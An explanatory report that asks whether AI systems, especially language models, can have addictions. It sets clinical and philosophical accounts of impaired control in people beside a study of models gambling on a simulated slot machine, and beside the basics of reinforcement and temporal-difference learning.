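# Can AI systems have addictions? Loss of control in people and in machines

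## What is addiction, and what kind of machine is in question?

Addiction is a lasting pattern of drug use, or of another behaviour such as gambling, in which a person has impaired control over the behaviour and continues it despite harm. The American Psychiatric Association, in *What Is a Substance Use Disorder?*, describes people who keep using a substance even when they know it is causing or will cause problems. Clinicians developed the concept for humans. Whether an artificial system could have an addiction is a much newer question, and the answer depends on which parts of the concept require a person or a body.

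A drinker might resolve to stop after her doctor shows her her liver results, pour away what is in the house, and still buy a bottle on Thursday, even though she would agree as she opens it that she should not. A machine example comes from *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), which gave language models (the kind of program behind chatbots) $100 and a simulated slot machine. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so the average loss was ten cents on every dollar bet. The model could stop after any round, but in some games it kept betting until the balance was gone.

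The drinker and the model in a slot-machine game both seem to continue a losing activity when they could stop. But the drinker broke her own resolution, is harming her own body, and has probably been drinking this way for years. The model may not have resolved anything, its dollars are numbers in a text, and it plays only one short game. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" to describe only the behaviour, without claiming that a model feels craving or withdrawal, and this report uses the term in the same way. People's dependence on chatbots is a separate subject, because the possible addiction there is the person's rather than the machine's.

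### The clinical criteria

Psychiatrists work mainly from two manuals. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), whose fifth edition, DSM-5, appeared in 2013 and whose revised text, DSM-5-TR, appeared in 2022. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the *International Classification of Diseases*, now in its eleventh revision (ICD-11). The DSM has eleven criteria for a substance use disorder. UCSF's *What is Substance Use Disorder*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, sorts them into four groups:

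- Impaired control: using more of the substance, or for longer, than one intended; wanting to cut down or stop and failing; spending a lot of time on using and on getting over it; craving that crowds out other thoughts.
- Social impairment: neglecting duties at home, work or school; carrying on although it causes trouble with family and friends; giving up activities that once mattered.
- Risky use: using in dangerous situations, such as driving; carrying on although it damages one's physical or mental health.
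- Pharmacological signs: tolerance, which means needing more to get the same effect, and withdrawal, which means symptoms as the effect wears off.

A diagnosis requires at least two criteria within twelve months. Two or three make the disorder mild, four or five moderate, and six or more severe. The pattern of use must also lead to clinically significant impairment or distress, according to the DSM-5-TR wording for opioids, which the British Columbia Centre on Substance Use (BCCSU) reprints.

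Any two criteria are enough for a diagnosis, so it covers more than addiction in the sense of impaired control. Of the 55 possible pairs, 21 contain nothing from the impaired-control group. Someone who has built up a tolerance and repeatedly drives after drinking could qualify for a mild disorder without ever having tried to stop. A severe disorder requires at least six criteria, and only 7 of the 462 possible sets of six leave out impaired control. (Symptoms do not occur at random, so these counts show what the rule permits, not how common such cases are.) The closer match between severe disorder and impaired control fits a common usage, which *Workplace Supported Recovery from Substance Use Disorders* mentions, of keeping the word "addiction" for severe cases. The DSM-5 itself leaves the word out of its official diagnostic terms, citing its uncertain definition and potentially negative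 connotation (quoted in Robinson and Adinoff, 2016, *The Classification of Substance Use Disorders*).

The Washington State Gambling Commission's *About gambling disorders* lists nine criteria for gambling disorder. A diagnosis requires at least four within twelve months, and it does not apply if a manic episode better explains the behaviour. Four or five criteria count as mild, six or seven as moderate, and eight or nine as severe. Five closely resemble criteria for drug use disorders: needing to stake more money to get the desired excitement, restlessness or irritability when trying to stop, repeated failure to cut back, preoccupation with gambling, and putting a relationship, job or education at risk. The other four are gambling when distressed, lying about the extent of it, relying on others for money to relieve a desperate financial situation, and loss chasing, which the manual describes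 as returning another day to get even.

Most of these criteria refer to a state of mind or a social tie that a record of bets does not contain. *Applying the DSM-5 Criteria for Gambling Disorder*, a study whose first author works in the online gambling industry, treats preoccupation as something an online casino can measure by the hours a customer spends on the site, the number of days with activity and the sums deposited. That seems reasonable for finding customers who may be in trouble. But these measures cannot distinguish a preoccupied gambler from a rich one who enjoys the game, and even a complete log of a language model's bets has the same limit.

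The ICD-11 definitions are shorter. WHO's *6C50 Gambling disorder* (2026) lists three features: impaired control over gambling (its start, frequency, intensity, duration, end and setting), growing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continuation or escalation despite negative consequences. The pattern must also cause significant distress or impairment. Gaming disorder has the same structure. *Alcohol and Substance Use Disorders Diagnostic Criteria Changes and Innovations in ICD-11* (Matone, Gandin and colleagues, 2022) explains that a diagnosis of drug dependence requires at least two of three features: impaired control, growing priority, and bodily signs of adaptation such as tolerance and withdrawal. The ICD-11 list omits craving and hazardous use, which both count in the DSM, and combines five DSM items about a substance taking over daily life into the single feature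 of growing priority.

In *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*, Fineberg also takes impaired control, growing priority and continuation despite harm to be the behavioural core of addiction, whether to drugs or to activities. These criteria are a natural starting point for a machine because none of them refers to a drug or a bodily state. But they presuppose an intention or judgement that fails to govern the behaviour, other interests that the behaviour displaces, and someone for whom its consequences are bad.

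### Why tolerance and withdrawal do not settle it

Psychiatrists once held a version of the view that withdrawal is the mark of a real addiction, but they gave it up. Popular accounts often still take this view, which would rule out addiction in a language model because it has no body to adapt to a drug.

Under the DSM-III of 1980, a diagnosis of "substance dependence" required tolerance or withdrawal in most cases. The manual therefore had no category for cocaine dependence, because stopping cocaine was thought to cause only brief withdrawal symptoms. The 1987 revision reversed this approach, using an example that Robinson and Adinoff quote. Surgical patients can develop a tolerance to prescribed opioids and go through withdrawal, but they do not have the disorder if they show no sign of impaired control over their use. The DSM-IV of 1994 stated that neither tolerance nor withdrawal is necessary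 or sufficient for the diagnosis.

The exception for patients still applies. In the clinician checklist in *Opioid Use Disorder*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, tolerance and withdrawal do not count toward a diagnosis for people who take opioids solely under appropriate medical supervision. The DSM-5-TR has a similar exception for people on methadone or buprenorphine, which doctors prescribe to replace a more dangerous opioid.

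A person can have a severe gambling disorder with no substance involved. *NODS-GD*, a questionnaire for gambling disorder, labels the need for ever larger stakes "tolerance", and restlessness on stopping is the counterpart of withdrawal. But these are two of nine criteria, and a person can be classed as severe while meeting only one of them. So the lack of a body does not rule out addiction in a machine. A system that needs stronger and stronger input to give the same response would not be enough to show addiction either, since the surgical patient also develops tolerance without being addicted.

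### From "loss of control" to "impaired control"

Nineteenth-century doctors described opium users as incapable of self-control, usually with considerable moral disapproval. The alcohol researcher E. M. Jellinek gave the phrase "loss of control" a more exact clinical meaning. In his 1952 account, the first drink set off a chain reaction that the drinker felt as a physical demand for more alcohol. Control was lost only after drinking had begun, so the loss did not explain why the person took the first drink. Jellinek later distinguished these drinkers from others who could regulate how much they drank on a given day but could not go a day without drinking.

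The idea had little place in the early manuals. In the DSM-I of 1952, addiction was usually a symptom of an underlying personality disorder. The DSM-II of 1968 allowed a separate diagnosis of alcohol addiction, on evidence such as an inability to go one day without drinking, but treated this inability as a sign of withdrawal. Robinson and Adinoff trace the 1980 criteria partly to Jellinek's attempts at classification, although those criteria defined dependence mainly by physiology. The 1987 revision adopted much of the dependence syndrome that Griffith Edwards and Milton Gross had described in 1976, which had one axis for physiological dependence and another for pathological use and its consequences. From then on, a clinician could diagnose dependence from behaviour. DSM-5 later merged "abuse" and "dependence" into one disorder of varying severity.

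Jellinek described loss of control as an all-or-nothing event, but it later came to be treated as a matter of degree. In ICD-11, "impaired control" covers how often and in what setting a person gambles, as well as whether they can stop once they have begun. Sources that still use the older phrase, "loss of control", also differ somewhat on its scope. *DSM-5 Criteria for Alcohol and Cannabis Use Disorders* applies it to one criterion, failed efforts to cut down. *Workplace Supported Recovery from Substance Use Disorders* also includes using more than intended, and lists craving as a physical symptom, while UCSF lists craving under impaired control. None of these sources explains what has failed in a person whose control is impaired, a question philosophers have taken up.

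### What addiction is not

A habit is an action that a familiar cue sets off with little thought, like reaching for the light switch on entering a room. Addictions usually include habits, but habit alone doesn't fully explain addiction. A person can normally interrupt a habit once they notice it and have a reason to. Habits also don't involve planning, whereas a gambler who works out new ways to get money for the next bet is acting flexibly and toward a goal.

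Strong preference is harder to distinguish from addiction, because the two can look identical from outside. Someone may spend every weekend at the poker table, lose steadily, and regard the money as the price of a good evening. Under the ICD-11 definition, the hours and losses are not enough to make this an addiction, because control must also be impaired. The difference tends to show when the person decides to stop, or when the losses grow large enough to give them good reason to. Someone who simply likes poker then goes home, while someone who is addicted means to leave but stays.

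Clinicians have spent decades trying to separate two meanings of "dependence." In the narrow sense, which this report uses from here on, it is the body's adaptation to a drug, shown by tolerance and withdrawal. The other meaning is addiction, and the DSM used "dependence" for its main addiction diagnosis until 2013, as ICD-11 still does.

The word "compulsion" causes confusion between addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). In psychiatry, a compulsion is a repetitive act, such as washing or checking, that a person feels driven to perform in response to an intrusive thought or a rigid rule, typically to reduce anxiety or prevent a feared event. The act is seldom pleasurable. Addictive behaviour generally starts from reward. Matone and colleagues describe both drug use and gambling as pleasurable at first, with the pleasure fading and the need for more growing. The difference is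 less clear in long-standing addiction, when many people use mostly for relief. ICD-11 has a further group, the impulse control disorders, for conditions such as kleptomania and pyromania (Billieux, Fineberg and colleagues, *Disorders Due to Addictive Behaviours and Impulse Control Disorders*). Below, outside the context of OCD, "compulsion" has a broader meaning, which is a motive that moves an agent to act even when the agent judges the act worse and has good reason to stop.

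A more basic disagreement is whether "addiction" picks out one thing at all. In *Philosophical Issues in the Addictions*, Glackin frames this as a question about natural kinds, which are groupings that reflect real divisions in the world and not just the interests of the people doing the sorting. On one account, the members of a natural kind share a cluster of properties because a common mechanism holds the cluster together. Addiction has a candidate mechanism, since Matone and colleagues report some evidence that drug and behavioural addictions involve similar changes in the brain's reward and motivation circuits. If that mechanism is what makes something an addiction, a machine would need it or a near equivalent, and matching behaviour would not be enough. If clinicians instead group addictions by their signs, as both manuals do, a machine could in principle qualify by showing those signs.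 Much of the disagreement about addicted machines is probably about which of these views is right, and taking a side requires knowing what goes on inside the machine.

### Language models and reinforcement learning

A language model takes a text and computes, for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), the probability that this token comes next. In symbols, it computes

$$p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t),$$

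where $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are the tokens so far. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how it turns any given text into probabilities. The text so far is the context. In a slot-machine game it holds the rules, every earlier bet and every result. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from the context on its way to an output.

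Suppose a model bets more and more as it loses. Its weights are the same at round ten as at round one, but the context has grown, which changes the activations. So whatever has built up over the ten rounds is in the text of the game, and starting a new game with an empty history removes it.

Weights change during training. Developers first train a model to predict an enormous body of human writing, adjusting the weights step by step so that the actual next token becomes more probable. Then they train it further towards the behaviour they want, often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is simply a number. The agent's policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Training changes $\theta$ so as to raise the total reward that the policy can expect:

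$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that usually makes later rewards count for less. For a language model, the state is the context, and the action is the next token or a whole answer. The reward may come from human raters, from a second model that predicts what raters would prefer, or from an automatic test, such as checking whether code runs.

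This technical sense of "reward" is easy to confuse with the everyday one. When a language model in ordinary use wins $30 on a simulated slot machine, it receives no reward in the technical sense. The win only adds a line of text to the model's context. The weights don't change, so the winning bet becomes more likely next time only if the existing weights make the model more likely to repeat a bet after reading such a line. By contrast, each drink can change the drinker's brain before the next one.

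Developers also train models to speak as a particular character, or persona, usually a helpful assistant. An instruction in the context can replace this persona with another, so the same weights can also produce a convincing ruined gambler. The training text contains many accounts of addiction by people who experienced it. A model that writes about having cravings may therefore be imitating those accounts, and we cannot tell from the words alone whether anything in the system corresponds to them.

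Researchers can also intervene on a model's activations, so they do not have to rely on words. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. The researcher replaces $h$, the list of activations at some layer, with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to find $v$ is to average the activations over cases with some property and subtract the average over cases without it. Lee and colleagues built a direction by subtracting activations in low-bet rounds from those in high-bet rounds, and adding it changed how much the models wagered. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, and the intervention ends when the researcher stops adding the direction.

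Most deployed language models do not change their weights during use, so they have no obvious counterpart to the way people develop an addiction. People with a substance use disorder usually move from experimenting to occasional use and then to heavy use, according to MSD Manuals' *Substance Use Disorders*, and the diagnostic criteria cover patterns over a year. If training has given a model a tendency to gamble recklessly, the tendency is there in its first conversation. If the tendency arises within a long context, it disappears when the context ends. A tendency could also develop more slowly, because some products store notes from one conversation and insert them into later ones, and developers may train a new version of a model on records of how people used the old one. Anyone who claims that a language model has become addicted needs to specify which of these routes they mean. Agents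 that continue to learn while they operate are closer to the human case, because each action and its reward can alter the policy that chooses the next action.

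## In what sense does an addicted person lose control?

A drinker who pours away all the alcohol in her house but buys another bottle on Thursday has impaired control by any clinical standard. That doesn't explain why she bought it. Her desire for a drink may have been too strong for anyone to resist. She may have been able to resist it but acted on a desire she wishes she didn't have. She may have changed her mind at the counter and changed it back on Friday morning. Or her control may have been intact, and she bought the bottle because drinking seemed worth the consequences, given the rest of her life. Each of these explanations has serious defenders, and each implies something different about what kind of mind someone or something must have to be addicted.

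### Irresistible desire and the brain-disease view

*Craving for drugs* (Pickard, 2024) traces the idea of an irresistible craving to the physician Benjamin Rush, who in 1812 reported a drinker's claim that he would pass in front of a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. The argument for the idea is roughly that people look after their own interests as far as they can, so someone who keeps using a drug when she can see that she is losing her health, her job or her family because of it must be unable to stop. On this view, she can't stop because her craving is stronger than any that other people feel. The argument is attractive because it answers what Pickard calls the puzzle of addiction, which is why anyone would keep using a drug when the harms so plainly exceed the benefits.

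Alan Leshner, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, argued in 1997 that addiction is a brain disease, and Nora Volkow, a later director, has defended that claim since. *Addiction and Moralization* reproduces the institute's definition of addiction as a chronic, relapsing disease in which people seek drugs compulsively despite the harm. The definition adds that drugs change the brain's structure and function.

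In *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021) defend the view that addiction is a brain disease. Meta-analyses of brain scans have found losses of grey matter in people addicted to alcohol, in the prefrontal cortex among other regions. For several drugs, they have also found altered activity in circuits that deal with reward, habit and self-control. Twin and adoption studies put the heritability of alcohol addiction at about 50%. Heilig and colleagues concede that many of the structural findings also appear in other psychiatric disorders. They also concede that most of the scanning studies compare groups at a single moment and so cannot establish causes, for which they rely on animal experiments.

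A changed brain might make a desire impossible to resist or only harder to resist, so none of this directly shows whether addictive desires are irresistible. Pickard rejects the idea that cravings are irresistible, but allows that addiction might still be a brain disease that affects choice.

It is unclear what an irresistible desire would be. Pickard sets out a test that the philosopher Gary Watson considered in 1999. You can't resist a desire if you try your hardest and fail, just as you can't move a slab of stone if you try your hardest and fail. Watson doubted that anyone could run this test, because the desire belongs to the person resisting it, so part of her works against the effort and she never tries her hardest. Pickard objects that the test leaves out rats, which cannot try to resist their desires but on which much of addiction science depends. In early experiments, rats with unlimited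 cocaine pressed a lever for it and neglected food and water, and 90% died within three weeks. For animals like these, she proposes two conditions for an irresistible desire: the behaviour persists no matter what, and the desire explains why it persists.

The two conditions are hard to meet together. Psychologists test whether a rat is pressing a lever for a reward by spoiling the reward, for instance by pairing the food with an injection that causes nausea. They then count how often the rat presses when pressing brings nothing. If it presses less than rats whose food wasn't spoiled, its behaviour depended on wanting the food and is to that extent flexible. If it presses just as much, a cue is setting off a habit, and desire doesn't explain the pressing. So the more rigid the pressing, the weaker the case for blaming a desire. A defender of irresistible desire could answer that perhaps nothing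 outweighs the desire for a drug, even though that desire would disappear if someone spoiled the drug. That seems a fair answer, and it makes the dispute about whether there is evidence that anything outweighs drugs for people addicted to them.

### What incentives can change

The psychologist Gene Heyman argues in his 2009 book *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* that drug use is voluntary because, like ordinary choices, it changes with its consequences and the available alternatives. One source of evidence is contingency management, a treatment that rewards patients for staying abstinent, typically with vouchers for drug-free urine samples. If craving compelled patients to use drugs, the vouchers should make no difference.

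Heilig and colleagues accept that the treatment works and that it shows people with addictions responding to rewards. They also report animal evidence that supports Heyman's view. In 1940, Spragg found that chimpanzees chose morphine over a banana only when they were physically dependent and in withdrawal. Much later, Ahmed and colleagues found that rats with long training in taking cocaine readily gave it up for a sweet drink. Cocaine suppresses hunger and thirst, so the food and water in the early experiments were weaker alternatives to the drug than they seem.

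The best-known human evidence comes from *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*. In Vietnam, 34% of the soldiers had used heroin and 20% had shown symptoms of dependence on it. In their first year back, 10% tried heroin and only 1% became addicted again. If everyone in that 1% came from the dependent 20%, about one in twenty of the dependent soldiers became addicted again. Most veterans said heroin was easy to get at home, so a lack of supply does not explain the result.

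The soldiers' ability to manage their desire for heroin at home casts doubt on whether it was irresistible in Vietnam. But nearly everything in their lives changed when they went home, including the danger, the boredom and the company. A soldier who stopped after going home might well have failed to stop had he stayed. The figures are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that heroin leaves a permanent and overwhelming craving than for the idea that a dependent soldier could have quit at will.

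Critics of the brain-disease view also cite surveys in which most people who have ever met the criteria for addiction eventually stop, many without treatment. Heilig and colleagues reply that such surveys include many people who were never clearly addicted. They cite a study that reassessed people five years after they were diagnosed with a lifetime history of alcohol dependence. A lifetime history cannot go away, so everyone should have received the same diagnosis again. About 90% of the women and 95% of the men recruited from treatment units did, compared with about 30% of the women and 65% of the men in a community sample. Some of the apparent recoveries in surveys are therefore probably errors of diagnosis, and the two sides are partly describing different people. Opioid addiction looks much more like a chronic disease, since fewer than 30% of survivors are stably abstinent after 10 to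 30 years.

On compulsion, Heilig and colleagues concede that most addicted people can choose well much of the time, and they say that theories of addiction never meant that a person literally cannot do otherwise. They claim that altered brain circuits make disadvantageous choices more likely, even when better options are available. They also ask where choices come from if not from the brain, but this settles little, because the brain also produces choices that have nothing to do with addiction.

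The claim that addiction makes drug use more likely is more plausible than the claim that it makes the desire irresistible, but it doesn't explain lost control. A strong liking for poker also makes a person more likely to bet, without necessarily taking away their control. In *Addiction is Not a Brain Disease (and it Matters)*, Levy (2013) similarly accepts that addiction may always involve some brain dysfunction, but argues that the dysfunction impairs people only in certain surroundings, so it isn't enough to make addiction a brain disease. The veterans fit his argument fairly well. Flying home is unlikely to have repaired their brains, so the change of surroundings probably explains much of their recovery.

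### Frankfurt's three addicts

If the strength of a desire does not distinguish control from loss of control, perhaps the desire's relation to the rest of the person does. Harry Frankfurt proposed this in a 1971 essay on free will. Watson (1982) reprinted the essay in *Free Will*, alongside his own criticism of it.

Frankfurt starts from first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as have a drink. People also have second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have or act on. A person's will, in his terms, is the desire that actually moves her to act, and she has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will. She can also want to have a desire without wanting it to be her will. A doctor who treats addicts, for example, might want to feel a craving for heroin so that he can understand his patients, but not want the craving to make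 him take any. Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act. He counts all animals and very young children as wantons.

He then imagines three drug addicts with the same physiological condition and equally powerful desires for the drug:

- The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to win. When it loses, he can say that a force other than his own moved him.
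- The wanton addict may feel the same two desires pulling against each other, but he has no stake in the result.
- The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If his craving began to fade, he would take steps to restore it.

On this account, losing control means having a will that is not the will one wants, and only the unwilling addict experiences the loss. Frankfurt says the willing addict takes the drug freely, although his will is not free, because the craving would have moved him whatever he had wanted. The wanton does not lose control in this sense because he has no view about what his will should be. All three might buy the same amount of the same drug on the same days, so we could not tell them apart by their purchases. Frankfurt also assumes that all three inevitably give in, which the evidence on incentives makes doubtful, but the account does not need that assumption. Someone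 who gives in on most evenings, but not all, can still want not to be moved by the craving.

Watson objected that a second-order desire is only another desire. Suppose the drinker wants a drink and also wants that desire not to move her. These desires conflict, and calling one "second-order" does not explain why it is more truly hers than the other. She might also be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails. Appealing to a third-order desire only raises the same question again.

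Frankfurt anticipated this objection and replied that a person can commit herself decisively to a desire, which leaves no further question open at any higher level. Someone who wants without reservation to concentrate on her work does not need to ask whether she wants to have that desire. Watson thought this reply either stopped the series arbitrarily or admitted that commitment, not the ranking of desires, gives a desire its authority. Greenspan reads Frankfurt as assuming that the person is wholehearted in order to stop the same regress. Watson seems right that a desire gets no authority merely from being about another desire. Second-order desires may still be good evidence of what a person values, because people who think something is worthless often wish they did not want it.

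Watson's own proposal replaces the levels with two sources of motivation. One is a person's values, which are the principles and ends she would defend, when calm, as part of a good life. These values and her beliefs about the facts together produce her judgements about what she should do, all things considered. Other desires arise independently of those values. For example, a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, even though he sees nothing in favour of doing so. Watson says that a kleptomaniac's thefts are compulsive because her desires to steal operate independently of her judgement, whether those desires were predetermined or arose at random.

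Watson noted two problems with his own theory. The gap between values and motives also exists when someone takes a second slice of cake against her better judgement, so it does not distinguish compulsion from ordinary weakness of will. He also conceded in the anthology's introduction that neither Frankfurt's theory nor his own can account for indoctrination. The citizens of *Brave New World* act on their values and have the wills they want, but other people instilled those values in them.

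### Acting against one's judgement, or changing it

The cake-eater's condition is akrasia, which means acting freely and intentionally against one's own better judgement. Socrates thought this was impossible because, as Glackin recounts from Plato's *Protagoras*, he held that nobody who believes a better course is open to them will continue on a worse one. Glackin gives the example of going to the pub when he has a chapter overdue. He goes against what he takes to be his better judgement, but wonders whether the pub in some sense seemed better to him. Aristotle separated reason from appetite, so he could accept that akrasia happens. On his view, we can see what is best but not want it enough if our appetites are badly trained. Many people have understood addiction as akrasia with unusually strong appetites.

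The drinker's behaviour may also have a Socratic explanation, in which she never acted against what she thought best at the time. On Monday she judged that she should stop. At the counter on Thursday she sincerely judged that one bottle would do no harm, and by Friday she again thought she should stop. Watson had described desires that alter a person's evaluations only while they last, and whose influence she later regrets. Neil Levy has argued, in work separate from his paper on brain disease, that an addicted person's preferences typically swing back and forth in this way, and that she lacks the ability to make her settled view govern her conduct over time.

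The philosopher Richard Holton explains weakness of will in terms of resolutions, which are intentions a person forms to hold out against inclinations she expects to have later. She is weak-willed if she reconsiders a resolution too readily when the inclination arrives. Most philosophers instead use "weakness of will" as another name for akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment. The drinker who persuades herself at the counter that she should have a drink is weak-willed in Holton's sense but not akratic. If she had kept her resolution while thinking it silly, the reverse would be true.

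Some people say, as they open the bottle, that they should not be doing it, which is a problem for any account based on shifting judgement. A defender could reply that they are repeating an earlier opinion they no longer hold. That may be true of some of them, but the same reply could be made in every case, so it is weak without evidence of the person's judgement apart from the drinking itself. Probably some people change their minds while others act against their own judgement. Holton's account does not cover people who have never tried to stop, because they have no resolution to break. Many people whose drinking is destroying them are in that position.

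### Why the change comes when the drink is near

A theory of shifting judgement ought to explain why judgement shifts when it does. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, found an explanation in the way people and animals discount rewards that are some time away. Experiments suggest that the value $V$ of a reward of size $A$ at a delay $D$ roughly follows a hyperbola:

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD},$$

where $k$ measures how steeply the agent discounts. Take $k = 1$ per day, and a choice between a reward of 50 and a reward of 100 that comes three days later. With ten days to go until the smaller reward, the two are worth

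$$\frac{50}{1+10} \approx 4.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{100}{1+13} \approx 7.1,$$

so the agent prefers to wait for the larger one. When the smaller reward is at hand, its value is 50, and the larger one, still three days off, is worth $100/(1+3) = 25$. The agent now prefers the smaller reward. The change comes two days beforehand, when both are worth about 16.7. The rewards have kept their size and $k$ has stayed at 1. Only the date is different.

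Economists usually assume exponential discounting instead, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its value with every day of delay, so that $V = Ae^{-rD}$. With $t$ days to go until the smaller reward, the ratio of the larger reward's value to the smaller one's is

$$\frac{100\,e^{-r(t+3)}}{50\,e^{-rt}} = 2e^{-3r}.$$

The $t$ cancels, so the ranking is the same every day. An agent with $r = 0.1$ per day always prefers to wait, because its ratio is about 1.48, while an agent with $r = 0.3$ never does, because its ratio is about 0.81. The second agent is impatient but consistent, so it would have no reason to pour anything away.

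Ainslie's theory also explains how people sometimes resist. The drinker can treat tonight's choice as a precedent, so that giving in now means giving in every time. Suppose she faces the same choice every four days and adds up the values of the rewards. Drinking each time has the higher total over twenty occasions, but over twenty-one, abstaining does, by about 91.1 to 90.8. A rule such as "I don't drink" can therefore hold even though she would choose to drink if she considered each evening alone. The rule holds only while she expects to keep it. One lapse is evidence that she won't, which may be why a single drink so often becomes a binge.

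Preference reversal is very common, however, and most people who experience it are not addicted. Ainslie's theory seems to explain temptation in general better than it explains addiction. A defender can say that drugs are an extreme case because they reward people quickly, while the harm builds slowly. Heilig and colleagues likewise describe addiction as a disorder in which people overvalue immediate rewards and their preferences tend to reverse. But the nearness of a reward explains less about a gambler who spends a week raising money for a bet, because he can't place the bet for most of that week.

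### Addiction as choice

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, in their 1988 theory of rational addiction, assumed a consistent agent throughout. In a simplified version, a person's past use forms a stock $S$, which current use $c$ adds to and which fades at a rate $\delta$:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = c - \delta S.$$

Her satisfaction $u(c, S)$ falls as the stock grows, because past use harms her and dulls the effect. But a larger stock also increases what she gains from one more unit now ($\partial^2 u / \partial c\,\partial S > 0$). Even someone who foresees all this and discounts the future exponentially may find that her best plan includes becoming addicted. One testable prediction is that smokers will cut down today if the government announces a cigarette tax for next year, because smoking now increases what they gain from smoking later, when cigarettes will be more expensive.

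An obvious objection to Becker and Murphy's theory is that some people try to stop and can't. The agent in their theory carries out the plan she has made, so she does not pour her whisky down the sink on Monday and buy more on Thursday. Becker and Murphy could answer that unhappy addicts have often had something bad happen to them and would be even unhappier without the drug. Later versions of the theory let people start without knowing how prone to addiction they are, so that they can regret having started. This explains regret, but not failed attempts to quit. The theory probably describes how a population of smokers responds to prices better than it describes anyone's struggle to quit. In its pure form it also contains no compulsion, because the agent never judges her own use to be the worse option.

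The view that addicted people choose to use drugs doesn't imply that they choose well. Satel and Lilienfeld (2014), in *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy*, stress that people use drugs for reasons, and say these become obvious when patients stop using and still struggle to build a rewarding life. Pickard (2017), in *Why Do Addicts Use?*, looks for the reasons in the value of drugs, people's circumstances and the stories they tell about themselves.

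Pickard (2026) develops one of these reasons in a later book, *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, which argues that being an addict can be an identity that a person values, with routines, friends and a place in a community. Members of a group tend to follow its norms for fear of losing their place in it, and the norm for an addict is to use drugs self-destructively. Giving up the drug then also means giving up the only identity the person can imagine having.

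Pickard's evidence comes mostly from people who are quitting. The psychologist Robert West asked chronic smokers who had stopped that week whether they were smokers or ex-smokers, and half said ex-smokers. Six months later, half of the self-described ex-smokers were still abstinent, but all of the self-described smokers were smoking again. West's study was informal, and people with better prospects of quitting may have been more likely to call themselves ex-smokers. Pickard reports that larger studies had similar findings but calls the research preliminary. Even if identifying as an ex-smoker helps people abstain, it doesn't follow that identifying as an addict keeps people using, a claim Pickard presents as a hypothesis.

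A critic might also ask how control is impaired if the person has a reason for each drink. A homeless man who drinks because a sober night on the street is worse may be making the best of a terrible position. Pickard can reply that she says addicted people keep *a degree* of control, and that someone can have a real reason to use and still end up far worse off. Her puzzle arises only for use that is profoundly against someone's own good, and it is unclear whether the homeless man's drinking meets that condition.

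### What each account requires of an agent

The accounts differ most in what they presuppose, and these presuppositions decide how much of the human case could apply to a machine.

| Account | What happens when control fails | What the agent must have |
|---|---|---|
| Irresistible desire | One desire wins, whatever else is at stake | Desires, and other things it wants or fears |
| Brain disease | Altered circuits make harmful choices more likely | A healthy way of working to depart from, and a life that can go badly |
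| Second-order desires | The agent acts on a desire it does not want to act on | Desires about its own desires, and some commitment to them |
| Values and motives | A motive operates independently of the agent's values | A standing judgement of what is worth doing, and motives that can conflict with it |
| Akrasia | The agent freely does what it judges worse | A judgement that it holds at the moment of acting |
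| Shifting judgement | The agent's view changes while the desire lasts | A settled view to leave and return to |
| Broken resolutions | The agent reconsiders too readily | Intentions formed to withstand later desires |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Preference reverses as the smaller reward gets close | Preferences between rewards at different times |
| Rational addiction | Control does not fail | Foresight, and tastes that past use alters |
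| Use for reasons | The agent chooses, at great cost to itself | Things it values, and a life that can go badly |

Compulsion involves several rows at once because it requires a motive, a judgement that opposes the motive, and some good that stopping would protect. Preference reversal requires much less. The hyperbolic formula produces a reversal given only two rewards due at different times, so a reversal alone isn't enough to show addiction.

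## Can a learning algorithm acquire an addiction?

People usually become addicted through repetition. A drinker probably starts for ordinary reasons and finds it harder to stop the more she drinks, so learning presumably plays some part. One influential theory traces addiction to a fault in a learning algorithm. Computer scientists developed the algorithm for machines, and neuroscientists later found signs of it in the brain. If the theory is right, an artificial agent running the same algorithm might also acquire an addiction.

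### Temporal-difference learning

The algorithm is temporal-difference learning. An agent that uses it estimates the value of each situation, meaning the total reward it can expect from then on, and corrects the estimate as it goes. The correction depends on the prediction error, which is the reward the agent received minus the reward it expected. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) illustrates this with a soda machine. If you pay for one soda and get two, the error is positive and you become more willing to use the machine. If you get nothing, the error is negative and you become less willing. If you get the one soda you paid for, you still enjoy it, but the error is zero and you learn nothing.

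Suppose the agent leaves state $S_k$ after a delay $d$, enters state $S_l$ and receives the reward $R(S_l)$. The prediction error is

$$\delta = \gamma^d\,[R(S_l) + V(S_l)] - V(S_k),$$

where $V$ is the agent's current estimate of a state's value and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The agent then updates its estimate by

$$V(S_k) \leftarrow V(S_k) + \eta\,\delta,$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets how much of the error it corrects at once.

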